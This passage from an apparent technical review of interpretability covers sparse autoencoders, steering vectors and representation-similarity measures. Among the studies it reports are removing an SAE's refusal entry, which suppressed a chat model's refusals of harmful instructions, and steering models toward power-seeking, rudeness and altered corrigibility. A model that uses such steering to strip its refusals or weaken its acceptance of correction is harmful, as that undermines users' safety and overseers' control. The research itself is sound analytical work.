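A made-up example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a general SAE leaves 35% of the variance unexplained and half of that is linear error, so 17.5% remains after the correction. If a medical SAE leaves 20% unexplained and a tenth of that is linear, 18% remains. The medical SAE's total error is much smaller, but its nonlinear error is slightly larger.

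The medical SAEs also had an advantage because the test text came from the same domain as their training text. About 94% of the examples in the collection came from one set of medical entrance exam questions, and every example was converted to the same format, with the question followed by the options and the answer. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning the style of exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues also trained on 49 million of the collection's roughly 50 million tokens, which left little unseen text from it for evaluation.

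### Matching the training text to the test text

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, ran a fairer comparison by testing in both directions. They trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Both had 32,768 entries and used 400 million tokens, but one used chat transcripts and the other used the broader text of the Pile. The variance explained was:

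| Training text | Tested on chat | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

Each SAE explained about 6 to 7 percentage points more variance on its own kind of text, with fewer active entries. The advantage came from matching the training text to the test text, since the chat SAE did hardly any better on chat than the Pile SAE did on the Pile, a broad collection. Chat transcripts cover many subjects, though, so they are not a very narrow domain.

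The choice of text made a larger difference for one concept, refusal. The refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful instructions minus the mean on harmless ones. A single entry of the chat SAE approximated this direction better than 32 entries of the Pile SAE combined. The researchers also took the entry in each SAE closest to the refusal direction and removed its direction from the model's activations at every layer. Removing the chat SAE's entry suppressed refusals of 100 harmful instructions more effectively than removing the Pile SAE's entry, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

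These results come from one small model and one SAE per dataset. Still, they show that a broad dictionary can miss a concept that matters for behaviour even when its overall error is only moderately higher than a narrow dictionary's.

### Finding text for rare concepts

Some domains have too little labelled text to train an SAE. Muhamed and colleagues start with a small seed sample, search a large web collection for similar documents, and fine-tune a general SAE on the results. For physics, they expanded 9,200 tokens from research papers to 13.9 million tokens of web text. They compared three ways to select documents:

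- BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the seed, giving more weight to rare words.
- Dense retrieval converts each text to an embedding and ranks documents by cosine similarity to the seed.
- TracIn takes the gradient of the SAE's loss on a document and its gradient on the seed, and computes their dot product. A positive value means that a small training step on the document should also reduce the loss on the seed. Because this is expensive, the researchers used it only to rerank documents that another method had found.

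All three worked better than fine-tuning on the whole web collection, judged by how well the language model predicted physics papers from the SAE's reconstructions. Dense retrieval beat BM25, and reranking improved results slightly more. On physics text written as instructions, the BM25 version did much worse. Repeated training on the seed sample improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, which suggests the SAE had partly learned the format of the papers.

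Muhamed and colleagues also changed the loss to give more weight to examples with large errors. If example i has loss L_i, the tilted loss over N examples is

(1/t) log( (1/N) sum over i of exp(tL_i) ).

The tilted loss approaches the ordinary average as t approaches zero, and the largest individual loss as t grows. With losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the average is 2 and the tilted loss at t = 1 is about 3.7. The example with the largest loss then gets 95% of the weight in the gradient, compared with 25% under the average.

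In a 64-entry SAE for a tiny story-writing model, tilting reduced the error on rare words but slightly raised the average error. In the physics SAEs, tilting made descriptions of entries better at predicting when those entries would be active. Without tilting, the specialised SAE reconstructed physics text better than the baseline, but its entries were no more interpretable. So narrow training doesn't always produce the interpretability gain that O'Neill and colleagues reported.

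The most practical test used a classifier that identifies people's professions from short biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier relied on gender. The researchers used SAE entries to find and remove the gender information, then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They fine-tuned the specialised SAEs on 8 million tokens, which they found using only five biographies as seeds. The table gives the accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy:

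| SAEs | Full size | Cut to an eighth of the entries |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 48.6% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 78.8% |
| General, classifier then retrained | 89.0% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, classifier then retrained | 89.5% | 88.5% |

With full-size dictionaries, retraining the classifier reduced the specialised SAEs' advantage from 12.5 percentage points to 0.5. With dictionaries an eighth of that size, the advantage remained large. This fits the capacity argument, since specialisation helped most when the dictionary was small. But the researchers made the small general SAEs by discarding seven eighths of the entries in trained full-size ones. A general SAE trained at the small size from the start would probably have been a stronger baseline.

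### Adapting a general dictionary

Fine-tuning a dictionary on a narrow domain can damage its performance on other text. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* by leaving the general SAE unchanged and training a small second SAE to predict the first one's error on domain text. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second SAE has no constant term, so it adds nothing when none of its entries is active.

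They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B with 1,024 extra entries and a billion tokens from each domain. The table compares the share of variance explained with the result of fine-tuning the whole SAE:

| Domain | General SAE | With extra entries | Fully fine-tuned | Fully fine-tuned, on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.837 | 0.448 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.829 | 0.517 |
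| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.515 |

The general SAE explained 0.719 of the variance on general text, and the extra entries barely changed this. They provided between half and three quarters of the gain from full fine-tuning, but added 5 active entries per activation. However, if the second SAE was trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce the variance explained on general text by up to 31%.

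The fully fine-tuned SAEs provide evidence that the narrowness of the inputs itself helps, which the chat comparison did not. They explained more variance in each domain than the general SAE did on general text, with both using about 50 active entries. But they became much worse at general text, even with more active entries.

Koriagin and colleagues' results don't show whether starting from a general dictionary is a disadvantage, because they did not train an SAE from scratch on each domain. In *Domain-specific SAEs*, Drori (2024) compared several methods, including training SAEs directly on textbooks, and concluded that the best choice depends on the user's needs.

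### Comparing dictionaries from different domains

With separate dictionaries for chemistry and law, an analyst can't easily tell which directions in one correspond to directions in the other. The separate regions of a mixture of factor analysers have the same problem.

Koriagin and colleagues' extra dictionary entries for different domains can be used together. With the entries for all three domains added at once, the variance explained on UN debates was 0.770, almost the same as with the UN entries alone. The sets can be combined because each one corrects the same general SAE and is rarely active on general text. This result does not show that dictionaries trained independently would contain the same features.

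Even two SAEs trained on the same text can differ greatly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, where the SAEs had 131,000 entries and were trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. A low overlap between a chemistry SAE and a law SAE would therefore be weak evidence that the language model represents the two subjects differently. A fair test would train several SAEs on each subject and check whether SAEs trained on different subjects share fewer features than SAEs trained on the same subject.

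### Performance on unfamiliar inputs

A dictionary can also fail on text unlike its training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs outside the training distribution activated more SAE entries and often had larger reconstruction errors. An analyst could use these increases as a warning that a dictionary does not suit a text.

Low reconstruction error would not guarantee that the entries are useful, though. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a test on images in which a supervised linear classifier on the original representation scored 0.998 out of 1 at identifying classes. The best combinations of SAE entries scored 0.897 and 0.752 for two SAE designs. The classifier's score shows that the representation contained the class information, but because the classifier had more supervision, the comparison does not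 show how much of the gap the SAEs caused.

Results on language models are similar. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether a model recognises that a question is answerable. Linear probes on the residual stream outperformed SAE features within a domain, while performance on other domains varied sharply. The SAEs contained good features, but the standard search method failed to select them. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and gave basic SAE research a lower priority partly for this reason.

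Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness. None of these results isolates the effect of narrow training, but they weaken the inference that an SAE is more useful for medicine because it explains more variance in medical text. Establishing that it is more useful would require a direct test against a linear probe.

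### Features of the data or of the model

A more basic objection applies to any method that decomposes activations without accounting for how the model uses them. Activations are transformed inputs, so they can contain patterns from the data that don't affect the model's later computation. For example, questions from two medical exams might differ in phrasing, and an SAE could have an entry for each exam's style even if no later layer responded to the difference.

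*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this concern. It models the embedding of a text as a sum of topics. If each topic has one fixed direction and each text uses a small, fixed number of topics, finding the most probable topics is equivalent to the task of an SAE with a fixed number of active entries. A topic model summarises a collection of texts, so by this account an SAE does too. But the language model might still use the same topics in its computation.

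Kissane and colleagues' results are similarly ambiguous. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. One explanation is that SAEs mostly reflect their training text. Another is that both models contain the direction, but an SAE learns it only if the training text activates it often enough.

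Narrow training could make the problem worse. The peculiarities of a small collection account for more of the variance, so they are more likely to get entries. A narrow collection may also lack the examples that separate two concepts. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions a for "older patient" and c for "chest pain", each of length 1, and uses them separately. If the two concepts always occur together in the training text, an SAE can represent them with one entry along a + c, which is sparser than using two entries and equally accurate. In broader text, some older patients have no chest pain, and for them the combined entry would leave half of the squared length of a unexplained. That error would push training toward separate entries.

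*FaithfulSAE* (2025) argues that training SAEs on text outside the model's own distribution produces "fake features", so it trains them on text the model generates. A medical collection that the model handles poorly could cause this problem, but a narrow collection isn't necessarily outside the model's distribution.

Intervening on an entry tests more directly whether the model uses what the entry represents. Removing the direction for an exam's style should leave the model's answers unchanged if the model does not use that style. Changing an entry the model does use should alter the output as the entry's description predicts. Removing the chat SAE's refusal entry suppressed refusals, as predicted.

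However, a successful intervention does not show that an entry is the unit the model uses. Removing a + c would change the model's answers because it removes information about both age and chest pain. To discover that the model treats age and chest pain separately, an experimenter would have to change a and c one at a time, and would first have to suspect that the entry combines two concepts.

Some researchers instead train SAEs to preserve the model's output as well as its activations. An SAE trained this way is less likely to represent a direction that later layers ignore, but it still does not separate a from c, because the combined entry preserves the output exactly on every text in the narrow collection. Separating them requires training examples in which one occurs without the other.

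## Does a concept have the same direction at every input?

Linear probes and steering vectors use one direction for a concept at every input. On the toy circle, no single direction works for "later" at every point, because the tangent turns with the angle. To find out whether directions also turn in real networks, researchers compute a separate direction for each image or cluster of activations and compare it with the global one. Low similarity could mean that the direction turns, but noise alone can also cause it.

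### One vector per image

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, study visual concepts such as "car". A layer of an image network outputs a grid of activation vectors, one for each patch of the image. Net2Vec, an established global method, finds one weight vector v for each concept. It computes v·h for the activation h at every grid position, enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image, and marks the areas with high values as belonging to the concept. Training chooses

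v = the vector that minimises the sum over images x of L(v, x),

where L measures the mismatch between the marked area and the area that a person labelled. A local concept embedding (LoCE) minimises L(v, x) for one image x alone, so each image has its own vector for the concept.

The researchers computed LoCEs for 3,212 image-concept pairs covering 19 concepts from the MS COCO collection, and 2,147 pairs covering 20 concepts from PASCAL VOC. They added 165 photographs of capybaras, an animal the networks had not seen in training. The six networks had between 5 million and 87 million parameters. MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and YOLOv5 are convolutional, while ViT, SWIN and DETR use transformers.

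Mikriukov and colleagues then arranged the vectors for all concepts in a tree of similar groups. Starting from the top, they split each group until over 80% of it belonged to one concept or it held less than 5% of the samples. On average, this gave 17 to 21 clusters for MS COCO and 24 to 28 for PASCAL VOC, depending on the network and layer. Because these counts partly reflect the stopping rule, the clusters' purity, the share of vectors that belong to their cluster's most common concept, is more informative. It ranged from 0.22 to 0.61 for MS COCO and from 0.25 to 0.72 for PASCAL VOC, so many clusters mixed concepts, such as cars with trucks and buses. Some of this overlap came from labelling errors, since a few vehicles had both a "car" and a "truck" label.

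A single concept could also split into several groups. In the object detectors DETR and YOLOv5, cars formed near, middle-distance and distant groups. The four classifiers had only the near and middle-distance groups. The researchers set the threshold for these groups by hand, so the number of groups depends partly on that choice.

They scored each predicted area by dividing its overlap with the labelled area by the total area the two cover. On 950 MS COCO samples, LoCEs averaged between 0.55 and 0.77 in every layer tested except SWIN's first three. But each LoCE was tested on the image that produced it, so these scores are an upper limit and can't be compared fairly with Net2Vec's. To get vectors that apply to other images, they averaged the LoCEs in each cluster and used the best-matching average for each image. This did about as well as Net2Vec's single vector, or slightly better. Averaging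 all the LoCEs for a concept did worse than Net2Vec.

One reason may be that a LoCE depends on the background as well as the object. Suppose that a network represents cats, sofas and lawns by perpendicular unit vectors c, s and l. The vector c − s separates a cat from the sofa in one image, and c − l separates a cat from the lawn in another. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.5, although the direction for cats is the same in both images. Mikriukov and colleagues regard this sensitivity to context as useful for finding biases, but it means that LoCEs can vary even when the network represents the concept in the same way.

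One image also provides few data points. A 7 by 7 grid has only 49 activation vectors, and a vector with 256 weights could usually match any labelled area on it, even a random one. Two tests suggest that LoCEs are more than chance fits. In the first, the researchers searched for the LoCEs closest to that of a cat beside a monitor, and most of the results were other cats near screens. Across all concepts, though, more than 20% of nearest neighbours belonged to a different concept. In the second, they refitted LoCEs after adding noise to the images. With noise at 1% of the brightness range, the average correlation between the old and new vectors was 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the network and layer. At 10%, it was 0.47 to 0.85. The noise test shows how stable a LoCE is for one image, but not how much the LoCEs for two images of similar cars would differ by chance.

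### Agreement among steering examples

Steering relies on a stronger assumption than probing does, namely that adding the vector will change the model's behaviour in the intended way at every input. In practice, the effect varies between prompts and is sometimes the opposite of the one intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis, looks for the cause in the activations used to compute the vector. It applies contrastive activation addition (CAA) to Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

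Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose individual activation differences had a higher cosine similarity with their average, the steering vector. It was also more reliable when the positive and negative activations were further apart along the steering vector, relative to their spread. An experimenter can compute both measures before steering, so low values are a useful warning that steering may be unreliable.

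Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Low values of the two measures are consistent with this explanation, but they would also occur if the behaviour had one fixed direction with a weak signal and a lot of unrelated variation around it.

In another of Braun's experiments, seven ways of writing the training prompts gave clearly different steering vectors for the same behaviour, but the vectors worked about equally well. This could happen if only one direction u affects the behaviour. Suppose two steering vectors of length 1 each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with u. If their other components are unrelated, the vectors have a similarity of only 0.49 with each other, but both move the activation equally far along u.

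### How much disagreement noise can cause

The size of the noise effect is easy to estimate for a difference of means. Suppose that a concept shifts activations by a fixed vector δ of length D, and that activations within each class vary independently in all d coordinates with standard deviation s. An average over n examples has a variance of s²/n in each coordinate. The difference between two such averages is

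v = δ + ε,

where ε has a variance of 2s²/n in each coordinate and an average squared length of 2s²d/n.

Now take a second estimate, v′ = δ + ε′, from new examples. The two errors are independent, so on average v·v′ is D². Each estimate has a squared length of about D² + 2s²d/n. Their cosine similarity is therefore approximately

D² / (D² + 2s²d/n).

The similarity between one estimate and the true direction δ is about the square root of this. With d = 4,096, s = 1 and D = 5, the values are:

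| Examples per class | Similarity of two estimates | Similarity of one estimate to the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A concept with D = 5 is easy to detect, since a threshold halfway between the two class means along δ would misclassify only about 0.6% of activations. Yet directions estimated from two samples of 100 examples per class look almost unrelated, because small errors in thousands of coordinates add up. With one example per class, the estimated direction's similarity to the true direction is about 0.06, so Braun's individual differences could agree poorly even if every input shared the same direction.

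Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, but the formula still holds approximately if s²d is replaced by the total variance within a class, which can be measured. Dividing the data into clusters reduces bias but makes each estimated direction noisier, because it is based on fewer examples. Noise pulls similarities towards zero but doesn't make them consistently negative, so the reversed directions that Lampinen and colleagues found during conversations are harder to explain by noise.

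A split-half test can measure the effect of noise. The analyst divides each cluster's examples at random into two halves and computes a direction from each half. If halves of different clusters agree as well as halves of the same cluster do, there is no evidence that the clusters' directions differ. Otherwise, the similarity between the true directions is approximately

(similarity between halves of different clusters) / √(r_A r_B),

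where r_A and r_B are the similarities between the two halves of cluster A and of cluster B. If the halves of each cluster have a similarity of 0.24 and halves of different clusters have a similarity of 0.12, the true directions have a similarity of about 0.5.

### Steering along a curve

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, propose a method whose push changes with the activation. It uses kernel PCA with a polynomial kernel, which in effect adds products of coordinates, such as h₁² and h₁h₂, to the original coordinates and then runs PCA on the longer list. Curveball usually includes products of up to two or three coordinates and keeps 20 components. To steer an activation h, it takes four steps:

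1. Convert h into its 20 components, z.
2. Add αẑ to z, where ẑ points from the average z of the undesired class to that of the desired class.
3. Convert the result back into an approximate activation.
4. Add the part of h that the 20 components could not reproduce.

A straight step in z corresponds to a curved path in activation space, so the same α can move two activations in different directions and by different distances. But Curveball uses the same conversion for all inputs, so it is a global nonlinear description, like the formula that recovers t on the toy circle. Raval and colleagues preferred a global method partly because neighbourhoods in high dimensions are hard to define without enormous amounts of data.

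They compared it with linear steering, which uses a single difference of means, on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four behaviours, the score is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour in a two-choice question. For four style traits, it is the increase in a judge model's rating out of 100.

| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
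|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

Curveball did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons and linear steering in five, with one tie. Curveball's gains were mostly on behaviours. On Llama, linear steering was better for three of the four traits, by a wide margin for humour and rudeness. Curveball's largest gain was for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) on Phi, partly because linear steering hardly changed any of Phi's behaviours.

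Raval and colleagues present two kinds of evidence that the activations are curved. The first comes from variational autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and decode it again. For 500 random pairs of activations per concept, they divided the length of the shortest path between the two codes by the straight-line distance between them. Many ratios were well above 1, but this can happen without curvature. The path length comes from the decoder's pullback metric, so it is in the units of activation space, while the straight-line distance is in the units of the codes. If a decoder multiplied every code by 10, every ratio would be 10 even though the space is flat. A decoder that stretched some directions more than others would give varying ratios, also without curvature.

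The second kind of evidence comes from comparing local directions with the global one. Raval and colleagues used k-means to cluster Llama's negative activations for corrigibility, then computed a difference of means between each cluster and its matching positive activations. Many of the resulting directions were far from the global direction and formed their own groups. They infer that different regions need different steering vectors. They don't report a split-half test or a comparison with random subsets of the same size, so noise could account for some of the difference.

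Clustering the negative activations can also tilt the directions in a way that more data would not correct. Suppose the concept always adds 1 to an activation's first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The second coordinate is the sum of two parts with mean zero and equal variance, one shared by the positive and negative activations in a pair and the other independent for each. In a cluster of negative activations whose second coordinate averages 2, about half of that average comes from the shared part. The second coordinate of the matching positive activations therefore averages only 1, and the cluster's direction is (1, −1). A cluster with an average of −2 gives (1, 1). These two directions are at right angles, although the concept's direction is (1, 0) for every input.

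A split-half test would miss this bias because both halves of a cluster share it. In this example, clustering on the average of each pair would remove the bias.

The steering results also weaken the inference. Corrigibility on Llama, the main example of varying directions, is the only behaviour for which linear steering beat Curveball. Raval and colleagues report that directions vary similarly for the other concepts, with clearer groups for behaviours than for traits, which matches where Curveball gained most. But they did not steer with the per-cluster vectors, which would have directly tested whether steering works better with a separate direction for each region.

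### Choosing a direction for each input

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, do steer with several directions. Their method builds on Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) and changes the same kind of activations, the outputs of the attention heads whose probes work best. For each head, IDEEA:

1. Divides the positive activations into between two and six clusters with k-means, and the negative activations into the same number.
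2. Pairs each negative cluster with one positive cluster. Each pair gives a direction from the negative centre to the positive one. Six clusters allow 720 possible pairings, and the method keeps the one whose directions are most similar to one another.
3. Chooses one of these directions for the current activation. The "min-perp" version picks the direction with the smallest component at right angles to the activation, so as to preserve the input's meaning. The "nearest-cluster" version finds the closest centre and uses the direction of its pair.

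Steering towards the centres of a mixture of factor analysers also makes the push depend on the activation, but IDEEA selects from a small fixed set of directions. K-means would find different centres even in a single round cloud, so having several directions is not evidence that the concept needs them unless choosing among them improves steering on new questions.

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Wang and colleagues fitted the directions on half of the questions and used cross-validation on the other half. They chose settings such as the number of clusters on four fifths of that second half and scored the remaining fifth. The score rewards answers that are both truthful and informative, because a model could otherwise do well by answering "I have no comment" every time.

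| Model | Unsteered | ITI | CAA | SEA | IDEEA, min-perp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 7B | 0.567 | 0.509 | 0.757 | 0.873 | 0.785 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.706 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.835 | 0.792 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.785 | 0.798 |
| Llama3 8B | 0.689 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.727 | 0.815 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.585 | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| Gemma2 2B | 0.279 | 0.463 | 0.294 | 0.271 | 0.572 |

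ITI is the closest comparison because it uses one mean direction for each head. Min-perp beat it on four models, by 0.28 on Llama2 7B, and was slightly worse on Mistral 7B and Gemma2 9B. These scores come from questions not used for fitting or tuning, so a direction that reflected only noise would not have improved them. However, IDEEA had 45 combinations of settings to choose from, compared with nine for ITI.

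SEA, or spectral editing of activations, keeps the parts of an activation most related to positive examples and removes those most related to negative ones. It applies the same linear operation to every input, yet it scored highest on Llama2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. On each of the other four models, one of IDEEA's two versions scored highest. Wang and colleagues report that min-perp improved on the unsteered models by an average of 34%, and SEA by 17%. Much of this gap comes from Gemma2 2B, where min-perp doubled a very low score. Without that model, the averages are about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA.

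The researchers suggest that using a single direction pushes many inputs towards refusal, while choosing a direction for each input lets the model stay on the question. Llama2 7B refused 37% of the time without steering, 31% with ITI and 8% with min-perp. But SEA also reduced refusals to 8%, so avoiding them doesn't require choosing a direction for each input.

IDEEA performed worse with fewer constraints. One variant replaced the fixed pairs with the positive and negative centres nearest to each activation. It scored below the nearest-cluster version on all six models, by 0.033 on average. Letting the number of positive and negative clusters differ lowered the score by a further 0.041. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to removing constraints that had kept the directions consistent with one another.

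On three other tasks, all with Llama3 8B, the advantage over a global method was smaller or absent:

- In a game about dividing money, the researchers steered the model towards four social preferences, such as competitiveness. The average increase over the unsteered model was 292% for nearest-cluster, 269% for ITI and 262% for min-perp. This test had no held-out data for choosing settings.
- When steered to turn left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones, the model succeeded 51% of the time with min-perp, 46% with nearest-cluster and 46% with CAA. The spread between folds was 5 to 8 percentage points.
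- On prompts designed to elicit toxic text, the share of safe responses was 92% with a single SAE feature, 85% with nearest-cluster and 79% with both ITI and min-perp.

Another useful control would be to pick one of IDEEA's directions at random for each input. If that worked as well as matching the direction to the activation, the benefit would come from having several directions or from how the method computes them, not from where the activation lies.

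*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small changes to a model's attention weights instead of choosing directions. These changes shift the model's activations differently in different contexts. To see how far the result departs from linear steering, they average the shift for each concept over many prompts and compute its cosine similarity with the CAA direction. They caution that if the similarity is low, the shifts could still follow some other fixed direction. A high similarity would not show that the direction is constant either, because shifts that vary from prompt to prompt can still average to the CAA vector. Measuring that variation would require comparing the shifts for individual prompts.

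## Do networks that look alike globally also look alike locally?

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and check whether the two sets of activations have the same arrangement. Because the layers may differ in width and each network has its own axes, most methods compare relations between inputs instead of coordinates. The arrangements can be similar globally but differ locally, in which inputs are neighbours, or the reverse. Even if they match perfectly on a dataset, the networks may respond differently to small changes in a single input.

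### Two measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing networks, measures agreement in the broad arrangement. Let X hold one network's activations for n inputs, with one row per input and the mean of each column subtracted, and let Y hold the other network's. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, with each matrix read as one long vector, and it simplifies to

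CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if no coordinate of one is correlated with any coordinate of the other. Another version, RBF CKA, replaces the dot product with a function that falls with distance. A bandwidth setting determines how much small distances count.

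Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the identities of each input's closest neighbours. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the sets of k inputs nearest to input i in the two networks,

overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose that two networks each represent eight inputs by a single number:

| Input | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
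| Network 1 | −12 | −11 | −9 | −8 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Network 2 | −12 | −9 | −11 | −8 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 12 |

Both networks put inputs a to d in one group and e to h in another. This large division dominates CKA, which is 0.98. But b is closest to a in the first network and to d in the second. No input has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for k = 1 is zero.

The toy circle gives the opposite result. With 1,000 evenly spaced angles, every point's ten nearest neighbours are the five on either side, on both the plain circle (m = 1) and the curve with ten frequencies (m = 10), so the overlap is 1. CKA is 1/√m, or 0.32, because only a tenth of the second curve's variance lies in the two dimensions that the plain circle uses.

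### More dimensions than inputs

CKA ignores rotations but not every invertible linear map. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method, ignores all such maps, which has some appeal because the next layer's weights could undo them. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure with this property is useless once a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

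Suppose X and Y each have n linearly independent rows and at least n columns. Some invertible matrix A then turns X into Y, so that XA = Y. If a measure s ignores invertible maps, then for any third representation Z,

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

With 1,000 inputs and 4,096 dimensions, the measure would give a trained network's activations the same score as random numbers. CKA avoids this problem because a rotation can't generally turn one set of points into another, but it gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Kornblith and colleagues argue that this weighting is justified because networks trained from different random starting weights have similar large principal components.

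### Similarity by chance

High dimensions also affect CKA, and this effect became important in a dispute about whether AI models are converging. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Part of their evidence was that more capable language models had higher similarity scores with vision models.

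*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that larger models would score higher even if their representations were unrelated. The first reason is that chance CKA rises with width. If two independent representations of n inputs each have d uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the squared entries of their sample cross-covariance matrix sum to d²/(n − 1) on average, not zero. CKA normalises this sum, which makes chance similarity about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. The figures for real activations are lower because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Chance overlap between sets of k nearest neighbours is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 1% for k = 10 and the same 1,024 inputs.

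The second reason is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, so deeper models have more chances for a high score. A model with 32 layers and one with 24, for example, give 768 chances.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score would be if the inputs did not correspond:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the maximum, s.
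2. Shuffle the texts so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the maximum again. Repeat this many times.
3. Set a threshold c at the 95th percentile of all these maxima, including the real one.
4. Report (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

With a threshold of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17, and a raw score of 0.3 becomes zero. Shuffling separately for each pair of layers would not be enough, because choosing the best pair would still inflate the result.

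They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching text from Wikipedia. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the similarity score correlated with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (the mismatch left after the best rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
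| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models therefore agree more about which inputs are neighbours, while most of the trend in CKA came from width and depth. RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the distances between close inputs, showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on distances, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A comparison of video and language models showed the same pattern, although neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability only for the larger video models.

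A correlation of 0.45 is well above zero, so the calibrated CKA scores don't rule out some global convergence. Gröger and colleagues present their result as a lack of evidence for it rather than a disproof. They also reason that global convergence would imply local convergence, because a perfect match of all distances preserves neighbours, but this implication holds only for a perfect match. In the example with eight inputs, CKA is 0.98 although no nearest neighbours are shared.

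### Scale or distance?

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two respects. CKA covers the whole dataset and depends on numerical similarities, while neighbour overlap covers small groups and ignores how far apart their members are. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that the contrast between them can't show which difference matters. They compare four measures instead:

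| | Which inputs are linked | Which inputs are linked, and at what distance |
|---|---|---|
| Local | neighbour overlap | neighbour overlap weighted by agreement on distance |
| Global | spanning-tree overlap | spanning-tree overlap weighted by agreement on distance |

The minimum spanning tree joins all n inputs using n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. One way to build it is to go through all pairs from closest to furthest, linking each pair that is not yet connected. The overlap is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. In the example with eight inputs, each tree links the inputs in order along the line. The trees share three of their seven links (b–c, d–e and f–g), so the overlap is 0.43.

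To include distance, You and colleagues first divide all distances in each model by that model's 90th percentile. They then give each shared link a weight of

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

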